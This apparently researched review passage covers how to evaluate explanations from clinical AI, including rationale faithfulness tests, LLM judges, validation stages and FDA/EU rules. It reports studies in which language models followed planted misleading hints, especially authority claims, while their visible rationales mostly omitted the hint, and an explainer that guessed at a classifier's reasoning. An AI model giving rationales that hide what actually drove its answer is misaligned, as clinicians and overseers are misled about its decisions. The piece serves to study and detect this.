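Most tests of attribution methods need a numerical score for each input, and a written rationale doesn't provide any. An evaluator can't run a deletion test on "his allergy and the positive test both matter here", because the sentence doesn't rank the two. An evaluator also can't judge a rationale by how well it is written, because language models write fluently whether or not their answers are right.

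The rationale also may not describe the computation that produced the answer. A language model generates text a word or part of a word at a time, and what it has already written can affect what comes next. Written reasoning can therefore influence the answer only if it comes before the answer.

Some systems separate the answer from the explanation completely. *Holistic AI in Medicine; improved performance and explainability* (Petridis, Margaritis and colleagues, 2025) presents xHAIM, in which a conventional classifier predicts, for example, whether a patient will die within 48 hours. A language model then writes the explanation from a summary of the record, the prediction and general medical knowledge. The language model has no information about how the classifier reached the prediction, so its account of that process is a guess. In one explanation, it writes that the classifier "likely weighed"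 a recent improvement in the patient's lungs.

### Four tests on an invented patient

A 24-year-old man has a sore throat, a positive test for streptococcal bacteria and a severe penicillin allergy. The hospital's language model recommends clarithromycin, an antibiotic unrelated to penicillin. Its rationale reads: "The test confirms a streptococcal infection. Penicillin is the usual treatment, but his severe allergy rules it out. His heart tracing is normal, so clarithromycin is safe."

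| What the evaluator does | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the allergy to "no known allergies" | Penicillin, with no mention of an allergy | Penicillin, but the text still mentions his allergy |
| Adds "a colleague recommends doxycycline", a poor choice here | Clarithromycin again | Doxycycline, with no mention of the colleague |
| Keeps only the first sentence of the reasoning and asks for the answer | A different answer | The same answer, so the rest may have contributed nothing |
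| Looks up each fact in the record | Every fact is there | Nobody recorded a heart tracing |

Evaluators can run all of these tests without access to the model's internals, but for the third they need to be able to make the model continue from edited reasoning.

### Changing or removing a fact

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited medical exam questions, for example by reversing a finding, changing the patient's age or replacing "acute" with "chronic". Across 11 open models, the answer stayed the same and the rationale didn't mention the new fact after 73 percent of these edits. One model still wrote about acute mountain sickness after the question had been changed to chronic mountain sickness.

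This result is less damning than it sounds because most of the edits weren't decisive. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 percent of them. The models were therefore usually right not to change their answers, and a doctor might not mention an irrelevant change of age either. A better test uses facts that clinicians agree should change the answer, like the penicillin allergy.

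Another version removes the facts that the rationale cites, one at a time, and asks again:

causal faithfulness = cited facts whose removal changes the answer ÷ all cited facts

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) reports 23 percent for six models on 150 questions. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 10 percent for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions.

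Low scores like these are hard to interpret because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, which causes the same problem as correlated measurements in a deletion test. The removals did more harm than good, lowering overall accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong, and GPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

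Random variation in a model's answers can raise its causal faithfulness score. Bolla and colleagues found higher scores for wrong answers than for right ones (0.40 against 0.21), and for questions where a model's answer varied between runs. They suggest that a consistent answer can come from a stable shortcut. A simpler explanation is that an unstable answer will often change after a deletion, whatever the evaluator deleted. In their worked example, about a newborn with a heart defect, they count "DiGeorge syndrome" as a fact that determined the answer, but this was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the case as printed, so there was nothing to delete. Evaluators should also ask the unedited question several times, to see how often the answer changes without any deletion.

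### Adding a misleading hint

Researchers can use hints to test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that influenced its answer. When Afolabi and colleagues added a line naming a wrong option as correct, GPT-5 chose that option 74 percent of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85 percent. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these tests, while GPT-5's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned it.

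Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of hint on 8,627 questions. One was a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer, and the other was a bare assertion that the wrong answer was right. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the response mentioned the hint.

| Model | Chose the wrong answer after false evidence | After a bare assertion | Response didn't mention the false evidence | Didn't mention the assertion |
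|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion misled every model more often, and the responses mentioned it less. An assertion attributed to an authority made GPT-5.4 choose the wrong answer 71 percentage points more often, compared with 4 points for one attributed to the patient. The effect of authority is worrying for hospitals, where a senior doctor's mistaken diagnosis can be copied from note to note until it looks like established history.

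A response that doesn't mention a hint isn't necessarily hiding anything, because the hint may have had no effect. When GPT-5.4 didn't mention the false evidence, it had chosen the wrong answer only 2 percent of the time. When it didn't mention the assertion, the figure was 61 percent. The most informative rate therefore covers only the answers that the hint changed:

disclosure rate = changed answers whose rationale mentions the hint ÷ all answers that changed to the hinted option

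Different kinds of hint should all point to the same wrong answer so they can be compared fairly. *Lie to Me* (2026) does this with six kinds, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key.

The result also depends on which text the evaluator reads. Many models generate a long reasoning trace before the response that users see. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, the traces mentioned the hint in 81 to 98 percent of cases, far more often than most of the responses did. But vendors of the leading models withhold the full trace, so a hospital may have only the less informative text.

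### Cutting the reasoning short

Xu and colleagues also shortened, reordered and corrupted the reasoning, then had the models continue from the altered version. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. They call such reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't affect the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning because it might still describe the right reasons.

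The question stays visible in this test, so a model can work out the answer again without the missing steps. Xu and colleagues' measure of early commitment is also too lenient, because it counts an answer as surviving if it stays the same after any of three cuts, and the mildest cut keeps 75 percent of the reasoning.

Linzmayer and Elhadad worked around the first problem using 40 traces in which R1-14B had given the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the beginning of each trace under the same question, without the hint, and had the model finish. When the hint had been false evidence, the model typically had at least a 50 percent chance of giving the wrong answer once about a third of the trace was included. When the hint had been a bare assertion, this took about 70 percent of the trace. The reasoning in these traces clearly affected the answer, but a reader would not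 have known where the error came from.

Most of the models Xu and colleagues tested were small, and models newer than GPT-5.4 are already in use. A hospital should repeat these tests on the version it plans to install.

### Checking each fact against the record

For the last test, a reviewer splits the rationale into claims and looks for each one in the patient's record. The rationale for the man with the sore throat makes three claims (the positive test, the allergy and the normal heart tracing). Two are in the record, so it scores 67 percent. The reviewer should also count important facts that the rationale leaves out, because a rationale that mentions only the sore throat would score 100 percent.

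Checking whether the facts cited in an explanation are true is probably the test most directly useful to clinicians. For example, clarithromycin can disturb the heart's rhythm, and a doctor might prescribe it because an explanation cited an ECG that was never done. But this test doesn't measure faithfulness, since an explanation can cite a true fact that had no effect on the model's answer.

### Using a language model as the judge

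Many researchers use a second language model to evaluate explanations because most clinicians don't have time to read thousands of them. This judge model receives the explanation, a rubric that defines each score, and usually the patient's data. It then scores the explanation or picks the better of two.

A judge assesses only what the rubric covers. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable Disease Prediction*, score mental effort, logic, medical evidence and balance, but not faithfulness, so an invented rationale could do well on all four. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *MedXplain-VQA*, score explanations automatically, partly on how many medical terms they contain. Their full system scored 0.68 and the baseline 0.38, but the full system also rewrites each question to ask for details such as "cellular abnormalities", which practically guarantees more medical terms.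 Nguyen, Dang and colleagues left validation with medical experts for future work.

Before relying on a judge, the evaluator should have at least two clinicians independently rate a sample of the same explanations. Average scores aren't enough to show agreement. If a clinician gives four explanations 5, 3, 5 and 3, and the judge gives them 3, 5, 3 and 5, both average 4 and they disagree every time. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual cases, after allowing for chance:

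κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the clinician and the judge each accept 90 percent of explanations, they will agree on 82 percent by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 91 percent gives a kappa of only 0.5. Fleiss' kappa makes the same correction for more than two raters. A weighted kappa suits scores from 1 to 5 because it treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

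Language models used as judges also tend to be biased towards longer answers, text in their own style, and sometimes whichever explanation comes first. The evaluator can limit the length of the explanations, use a judge from a different developer than the model that wrote them, and randomise their order.

### Two validations against human ratings

Petridis and colleagues had their judge list possible faults in each xHAIM explanation and then score it from 1 to 5. Two of the researchers rated 50 explanations for each of two tasks, detecting fluid around the lungs and predicting death within 48 hours. The team then used the judge alone on 1,000 explanations.

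| Average score | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Judge, same 50 | Judge, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung fluid, citations | 4.26 | 4.00 | 4.18 | 4.15 |
| Lung fluid, factual accuracy | 4.26 | 3.96 | 4.20 | 4.14 |
| Lung fluid, overall quality | 3.84 | 3.80 | 3.90 | 3.85 |
| Death, citations | 3.74 | 3.68 | 3.42 | 3.54 |
| Death, factual accuracy | 3.64 | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.48 |
| Death, overall quality | 4.00 | 3.80 | 4.04 | 3.86 |

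Similar averages can't establish the judge's reported strong alignment with human judgement, and the averages aren't always similar. With a pass mark of 3.5, the explanations of death predictions would have failed on citations and factual accuracy under the judge's averages but passed under both annotators'. Overall quality scores are also a poor guide to accuracy. The explanations of death predictions were less accurate than those for lung fluid, but neither the annotators nor the judge gave them lower marks for overall quality.

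*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more informative validation. It uses two methods to analyse predictions from models that use 48 hours of intensive care data to predict outcomes such as death. The paper's own method groups related measurements into labelled concepts, such as worsening kidney injury. The other method, integrated gradients, lists individual measurements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each analysis into an explanation of under 150 words. GPT-4o and four experienced clinicians then compared the two explanations for each of 50 patients.

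| Which explanation is better? | Clinicians' majority: concepts / gradients / tie | Judge: concepts / gradients / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Helps decide what to do next | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Faithful to the analysis behind it | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

The judge's and clinicians' totals for the first two questions lean in the same direction, but their agreement on individual pairs was close to chance. The average kappa between the judge and a clinician was −0.03 for concepts, −0.01 for next steps and 0.08 for faithfulness. Agreement among the clinicians was also low (0.04, 0.18 and −0.06).

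Yeo and colleagues attribute this partly to differences in how readily each clinician called a tie. On faithfulness, one clinician called 45 ties and another called none. They note that when two clinicians both chose a side on the concepts question, they agreed 68 percent of the time. However, all four clinicians mostly preferred the concept-based explanations, and given their individual preferences, they would agree about 64 percent of the time by chance. Shao and colleagues had three clinicians choose between explanations without the option of a tie, which hides this kind of uncertainty.

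The judge also seems to have favoured explanations with good labels. When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels from the concepts, its preference on the first question fell from 33–15 to 24–23. When a language model first summarised the integrated gradients results into its own concepts, the explanations based on those results won 39–11.

### Can readers judge faithfulness from the text?

Clinicians mostly can't tell which of two written explanations is more faithful. The 42 ties are what one would expect if both explanations read well and nothing in them showed which was more faithful. The clinicians' task was easier than judging faithfulness to the model, because they could see the analysis behind each explanation and only had to compare the explanation with it. Claude had also received the patient's full data, so it could have written a convincing account with little help from either analysis.

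A reader can notice some failures in the text, such as reasoning that supports one drug when the answer names another, or a cited test that isn't in the record. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a language model look for answers that a hint had corrupted. It caught 78 percent of them, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, when it had guidance on what to look for and an open model's reasoning trace. It caught at most 32 percent from the visible responses.

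Patients are likely to find written explanations harder to evaluate than clinicians do. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate three models' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians rated the models clearly differently, but the laypeople gave all three similar ratings. Even the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, which don't show how a model reached its answer.

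### What a judge can replace

Like heatmap overlap, a language model judge is a metric without users, although it is calibrated using clinicians' ratings. It can take over repetitive reading where people agree on the right answer. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, GPT-4.1 labelled whether each text mentioned the hint, and its labels agreed very closely with a human annotator's on a sample of 100 questions (κ = 0.94). A judge may also be suited to checking citations against the record, although the xHAIM results don't yet show that it finds the same errors as a person. A hospital could also use a judge to screen explanations after each software update and send the worst ones to clinicians.

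An automated judge that scores only the text of an explanation can't replace a study of clinicians' decisions. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, doctors followed wrong diagnoses far more often when the advice was a list of five, and such a judge can't measure that effect. It is also a poor substitute for clinicians' opinions on questions where they disagree, because there is no agreed answer to calibrate it against.

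Calibration can go out of date whenever the vendor changes the judge or the model that writes the explanations, or changes the instructions to either. Clinicians should therefore keep rating a small random sample of explanations. If they see only the explanations that the judge marked down, they will miss any faults in those it rated well.

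## Validating an explanation feature for clinical use

Clinical validation means showing that software works for its intended users and patients in its intended setting. A list of factors can be faithful to the model and help nurses in a reader study, but still be useless on the ward if it appears ten minutes after the nurse has called the doctor. Machine learning developers also use "validation" to mean tuning a model on held-back data. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices tells companies to use the word only in its regulatory sense. Buyers should ask how a vendor "validated" its explanations, because it may only have calculated a deletion score.

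### What clinical validation adds to good scores

Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that evaluators should connect a model's output to a defined user, a clinical decision, an action and a measurable outcome. For the sepsis list, the user is a ward nurse, the decision is whether to call a doctor now, the action is the doctor's examination, and the outcome is how soon a patient with sepsis gets treatment. The list can affect that outcome only by changing what the nurse does, so a vendor can't validate it without naming the decision it is meant to inform.

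Sepsis is also an example of why the reference standard matters. No single test can confirm it, so clinicians infer it from signs of infection and failing organs. It's better to have two clinicians review each record independently, without seeing the score or the list, and a third settle disagreements, than to count patients as septic if doctors took blood cultures and gave antibiotics. That label reflects the doctors' suspicion, and so does the time of the blood test, so a model that relies on the time would do very well against the label. The clinicians' review is a standard only for the score, because the list is a claim about the model.

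The test should use consecutive patients, meaning everyone admitted over some period, because hand-picked clear cases make any software look good. The evaluator should also report results by patient group. Suppose the hospital tests 300 lists and finds 21 wrong, the most its pass mark allows.

| Patients | Lists tested | Wrong lists | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After surgery | 60 | 12 | 20% |
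| All others | 240 | 9 | 4% |
| **Total** | **300** | **21** | **7%** |

The list passes overall, but its error rate after surgery is twice the hospital's 10 percent limit. Although that group has only 60 patients, its 95 percent confidence interval, about 12 to 32 percent, is entirely above the limit, so chance probably doesn't explain the result. The hospital could switch the list off for surgical patients until the vendor finds the cause.

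### The stages of validation

The order below starts with the tests that are cheapest and can't harm anyone.

| Stage | What to measure about the explanation | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stored records from other hospitals | Wrong lists, stability and share of the contributions shown, by hospital and patient group | A hospital or group that exceeds the limit |
| Reader study | Right alerts followed, wrong alerts resisted, time taken, misreadings | Nurses follow more wrong alerts than the pass mark allows |
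| Silent running | Delay, missing measurements, wrong lists on live data | Late lists, or a failure on live data |
| Early live evaluation | How often nurses read the list, what they misread, why they overrule alerts | Harm or a near miss that the list contributed to |
| Trial with and without the explanation | Time to a doctor's visit, needless calls, treatment | Harm, or no benefit that justifies the extra reading |
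| Monitoring | Wrong lists each month, changes in the top factors, overruled alerts | A result outside the agreed range |

**Stored records from other hospitals.** Moving the sepsis score to another hospital can change the explanation even if the model stays the same. The surgical patient's contributions add up to 24 points because her score is 32 and the average patient's is 8. If the average at the second hospital is 5 and the software uses local patients as its reference, her contributions must add up to 27. Her nurse would see different contributions for the same score. The evaluator should record which patients serve as the reference and treat a new reference group as a change to the explanation method.

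**Reader study.** The hospital needs the three conditions described earlier, but it should show nurses both false alarms and patients who have sepsis but a low score. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) defines automation bias as over-relying on an automated suggestion, and includes both following incorrect advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. False alarms test only the first. When a patient with sepsis has a low score, the list may be actively harmful, since "normal temperature, −3" could reassure a nurse who was about to call.

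In **silent running**, the software now runs on live patient data, but nobody on the ward sees its output. Stored records can hide timing problems. If a nurse takes blood at 2 a.m. and the laboratory reports the lactate at 3, the stored record may show the result at 2. A test on stored records would then give the model the result an hour before it was available on the ward. Lists produced live may rely on older measurements or leave lactate out.

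At 2,000 alerts a year, the hospital would need about 55 days to collect 300 lists. It would then apply the same pass mark as before. It should also measure the score's accuracy during this period, because accuracy is harder to measure once staff respond to alerts. If an alert leads to early antibiotics that stop the infection, the patient's organs may never fail, and a reviewer could count the useful alert as a false alarm.

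**Early live evaluation.** At this stage, a few wards use the software while evaluators watch closely. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) shows what can go wrong in routine use. It reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an FDA-cleared tool that marked suspected bleeding on the image.

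| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the AI when it agrees with my own interpretation | 51% |
| The tool fits smoothly into our workflow | 49% |
| The AI has improved the quality of care | 20% |
| False alarms are infrequent enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| The AI has reduced my reading time | 11% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |

Seven comments were complaints that the output was late or missing when the radiologist dictated the report. Others were requests for more precise marking of the bleed. A reader study would not detect the delays, because it always shows the annotation on time.

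This survey is limited because it measured opinions, and annoyed radiologists may have been more likely to answer. It also didn't compare the tool with and without its markings, so the complaints about false alarms are mostly about the output. The 3 percent figure still matters for explanations, because if radiologists almost never trust the AI when they disagree with it, the markings can rarely correct their mistakes.

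An early live evaluation is too small to show that the list is safe. Even if the list causes no harm in the first 100 alerts, the true rate of harm could be as high as 3 percent, or 60 cases a year at this hospital. The evaluators should look for faults they can fix, such as a nurse misreading "+12" as a rise in lactate.

### A trial of the explanation itself

A trial that compares the sepsis software with ordinary care can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of the alert, and a reader study with only two conditions has the same problem. Both groups in the trial should get the alert, but only one should see the list. Randomising wards is safer than randomising patients, because nurses can't forget what they have learned about the model from the lists when they treat patients in the other group.

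The main outcome could be the share of patients with sepsis whom a doctor sees within 30 minutes of their first alert. Later alerts are less suitable because the nurse's response to the first one can affect them. The trial also has to count needless calls.

Suppose 70 percent of these patients see a doctor in time after an alert alone, and the hospital hopes that the list will raise this to 75 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the trial needs about 1,250 patients with sepsis in each group. Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, since the same staff treat them. With 50 patients per ward and a modest correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial needs nearly twice as many patients, or about 50 wards in each group. To detect a fall in deaths from 15 to 14 percent, it would need more than 19,000 patients in each group, even without adjusting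 for the similarity within wards.

Few hospitals could run such a trial alone. The vendor can more easily run one across many hospitals, and a buyer can reasonably ask for the result. If the list passed the earlier stages, the hospital can still use it without a trial, but shouldn't tell staff that it improves care.

### Monitoring, and when to repeat a stage

After release, software can repeat the wrong-list test on every alert if the vendor lets the hospital run the model on altered records. The hospital gets about 167 alerts a month, so if 5 percent of the lists are normally wrong, it should expect about eight wrong lists a month. Seventeen or more would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100. The hospital should also track how often each factor comes first. If lactate suddenly comes first far less often, the laboratory may have changed its equipment or how it reports results.

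The following rules are a reasonable minimum for repeating tests after a change. The hospital should agree on them with the vendor before the first update.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording or layout, same contributions | Tests of understanding; the reader study if the top factors look different |
| New attribution method or reference patients, same model | All tests without users, the reader study and a short silent run |
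| Retrained model, same inputs | Tests on outside records and silent running; the reader study if the error rate or the usual top factors change |
| New hospital | Silent running and early live evaluation |
| New kind of user or patient | Everything from the tests on stored records onwards |
| Written rationale instead of a list | Everything except the accuracy tests of the unchanged score |

When the attribution method changes (second row), earlier results for the list no longer apply, because nurses could see a different reason beside every score. This change is easy to overlook since every score stays the same, and a vendor may consider it a cosmetic update.

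### What the reporting guidelines leave out

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose. They don't set pass marks, and a badly designed study can follow one fully. Three of them cover most of these stages.

| Guideline | Type of study | What it asks researchers to report |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Development or testing of a prediction model | Patients, outcomes, inputs, missing data, and performance overall and in subgroups |
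| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early live evaluation | How users saw the output, how it fitted into their work, when they departed from its advice and why, errors and harm |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Software version, handling of inputs, skills users need, how the output contributed to decisions, analysis of errors |

DECIDE-AI comes closest to covering explanations. Researchers could naturally describe a heatmap or a list under its items on what users saw and why they departed from the AI's advice. Del Gaizo and colleagues cite it for the point that early evaluation should look at workflow, human factors and unintended burdens as well as accuracy.

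None of the three checklists has a separate item for whether an explanation reflects the model, stays stable or changes decisions beyond the effect of the model's output. A trial comparing AI plus heatmaps with ordinary care could therefore follow CONSORT-AI fully and still leave readers unable to tell whether the heatmaps had any effect. FUTURE-AI, a broader framework, includes explainability among its principles, as Baydili and colleagues note, but it covers the whole life of a system and isn't a checklist for reporting a single study.

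Researchers can fill the gap with a short addition to any of the three. It should name the attribution method, its version and its reference patients, show the screen users saw, and report the faithfulness and stability results for that study's patients. Most of this would fit in the scorecard that Lago and colleagues propose.

### What the FDA requires

In the United States, decision support software is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. An explanation can therefore affect whether a product qualifies. In its current guidance, dated 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies. It also recommends showing them relevant information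 about the patient and noting any missing values.

In one example from the guidance, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but the FDA still considers it a device because clinicians can't tell which information from the record it uses, whether the test data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

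No explanation would exempt the sepsis score from being a device. The FDA lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alert as a device, reasoning that a clinician making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert. Software that analyses medical images is also a device, however good its explanations are, because it fails a different criterion for exemption.

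The guidance is not binding and sets no numerical threshold for explanations. It says developers may need usability testing but doesn't describe a test of whether the variables on the screen are the ones that influenced the output.

Once software counts as a device, the company usually needs the FDA's clearance before selling it. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices. Most took a route that requires the company to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Clearance by this route is not evidence that an explanation improves decisions, since the older product's maker may never have had to show that either.

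The FDA's more detailed advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft, issued in January 2025 and marked "not for implementation". In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reported in October 2026 that finishing the draft was among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes three areas that the draft covers under transparency: the model and its logic, the user's experience and workflow, and labelling. Companies can use the draft to anticipate what reviewers may ask, but they do not have to follow it.

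Older checklists also need care because on 7 January 2026 the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin reported in *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The decision support guidance issued three weeks later still refers to a document with that title but links to the international regulators' version.

Changes to a device after clearance generally need a new submission unless they are covered by a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes and how it will assess them. The FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). A vendor that expects to retrain the sepsis model every year could include the wrong-list test and its pass mark in the plan. Otherwise, it might check only the new model's accuracy.

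Replacing the list with a rationale from a language model could be a bigger step. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. In August the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess and monitor such devices, but the paper creates no requirements.

### What the EU requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if the EU's device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they almost certainly would for the sepsis score. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed most of these duties.

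| Article | Main requirement | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 13, transparency | Users' organisations can interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover accuracy, limits and, where applicable, information that helps explain the output | 2 August 2028 for medical devices; 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 14, human oversight | The people in charge can understand the system's limits, stay aware of over-reliance, interpret the output correctly and overrule it | The same |
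| 86, right to an explanation | A person whom a decision significantly harms can ask for the system's role in it and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 13 doesn't require a vendor to provide SHAP values or a heatmap. A vendor could argue that a well-calibrated score with clear instructions lets a hospital interpret the output. Article 14 is stricter about any explanation the vendor does include. If nurses follow more wrong alerts when they see the list, the list undermines the awareness of over-reliance that Article 14 is meant to ensure. A reader study would be good evidence either way, though the Act doesn't specifically require one and sets no numerical threshold for explanations.

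The right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only decisions based on the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare or sorting emergency patients by urgency. Most medical devices are classified as high-risk by a different route, so the surgical patient probably couldn't use Article 86 to get an explanation of her sepsis score. A similar program that ranked patients in an emergency department might be covered. The right is to an explanation of the decision and the AI's role in it, which a list of factors alone wouldn't provide.

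The 2026 amendments postponed the chapter that defines high-risk systems but not the chapter that contains Article 86. The right therefore already applies formally, but it probably has little practical effect until the Annex III rules begin in December 2027.

Software already in use before the start date is exempt unless its design changes significantly. But if it is intended for public authorities, the provider and the user must comply by 2 August 2030. A public hospital that installs the sepsis score in 2027 may therefore lose its exemption on that date. It is unclear under the regulation whether a new attribution method counts as a significant design change.

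Device makers had hoped to escape the separate AI rules. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption and medical devices did not. The Commission can still limit particular duties where device law already gives equivalent protection, and it must publish guidelines on the overlap by 1 August 2027. It must also request technical standards that cover the AI Act and existing product law together, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). If Europe gets numerical limits for explanations, the committees that write these standards may well set them.

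### Does validation make explanations unnecessary?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021 that current methods can't explain individual cases well enough to guide a patient's care. They recommended thorough validation as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations, and warned against making explainability a condition for clinical use. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

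1. A post-hoc explanation only approximates the model, so it can be wrong for the patient in front of the clinician.
2. Even an accurate one needs interpretation. A heatmap shows where the model looked, not what it found there.
3. Clinicians fill this gap with their own expectations, so a plausible explanation reassures them whether or not the output is right.
4. A case-level explanation therefore can't tell them whether to trust the output for this patient.
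5. Validation can show how often the model is right, and for which patients.
6. Hospitals should therefore rely on validation, and keep explanations for developers and auditors who study a model's behaviour across many cases.

The first three premises have held up well. Attribution methods disagree, faithful heatmaps can be ambiguous, and clinicians often trust wrong outputs that come with explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept much of this but argue that the second premise applies mostly to images. A pixel means nothing by itself, but a nurse knows what high glucose means and can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the model's output.

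That reply is only partly convincing. A nurse who knows what lactate means still can't tell whether the model used it properly. After surgery, for example, a high lactate looks like a sensible reason even if the patient doesn't have sepsis. The reply works better for strange factors, such as the time of the blood test, which any nurse would question.

The step from the fifth premise to the conclusion is weaker, because validation gives rates for groups and a model can fail in a new way after the study ends. Cinà and colleagues also call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since a hospital can have both. That is true, but an explanation takes time to read and can mislead, so a hospital still needs a reason to add one to a validated model.

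Other critics add that medicine already uses drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, as long as trials show that they work. Cinà and colleagues answer that drugs are a poor comparison, since hospitals let only specialists operate complex machines such as X-ray equipment because someone has to understand how they fail. They give a stronger answer in their earlier preprint, also called *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022), where they point out that AI can become unreliable when its input data change. Unlike a drug, the sepsis score may change when the hospital replaces its laboratory equipment.

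They also object, correctly, that randomised trials are slow and expensive and often study unrepresentative patients, but these weaknesses don't make explanations more reliable.

The positive case for explanations rests on three uses, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

**Error detection.** Controlled studies so far give little support to the claim that explanations help clinicians notice when an output is wrong. Anyone who wants to put an explanation on a nurse's screen for this purpose should have to show that it works in that setting.

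**Contestability.** A patient or clinician who wants to challenge a decision needs to know its grounds. Validation can't supply them, since knowing that "the model is right 90 percent of the time" gives a patient nothing specific to dispute. An unfaithful explanation is worse than none for this purpose. If it cites a patient's weight when the model never used it, he might prove that the recorded weight was wrong without changing the decision. Contestability therefore justifies providing faithful explanations on request, but not showing a heatmap beside every output.

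Cinà and colleagues worry that clinicians will lose control and merely carry out interventions that someone else has proved effective. They have become more cautious about how far explanations can prevent this. They called explainable AI "our main tool against loss of control" in 2022, but only "a useful tool" in 2025. They also used to claim that explanations lead developers to discard the vast majority of models as implausible before testing, but now say only that this may happen.

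The case for control is strongest outside direct patient care. Reviewing explanations across thousands of patients might reveal shortcuts that validation misses, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept this use. The remaining disagreement is mainly about what to show a clinician treating one patient. A trial with and without the explanation can answer that for a particular product. Until the sepsis list has been tested in such a trial, the hospital could reasonably show nurses only the score and let its safety team study the lists.
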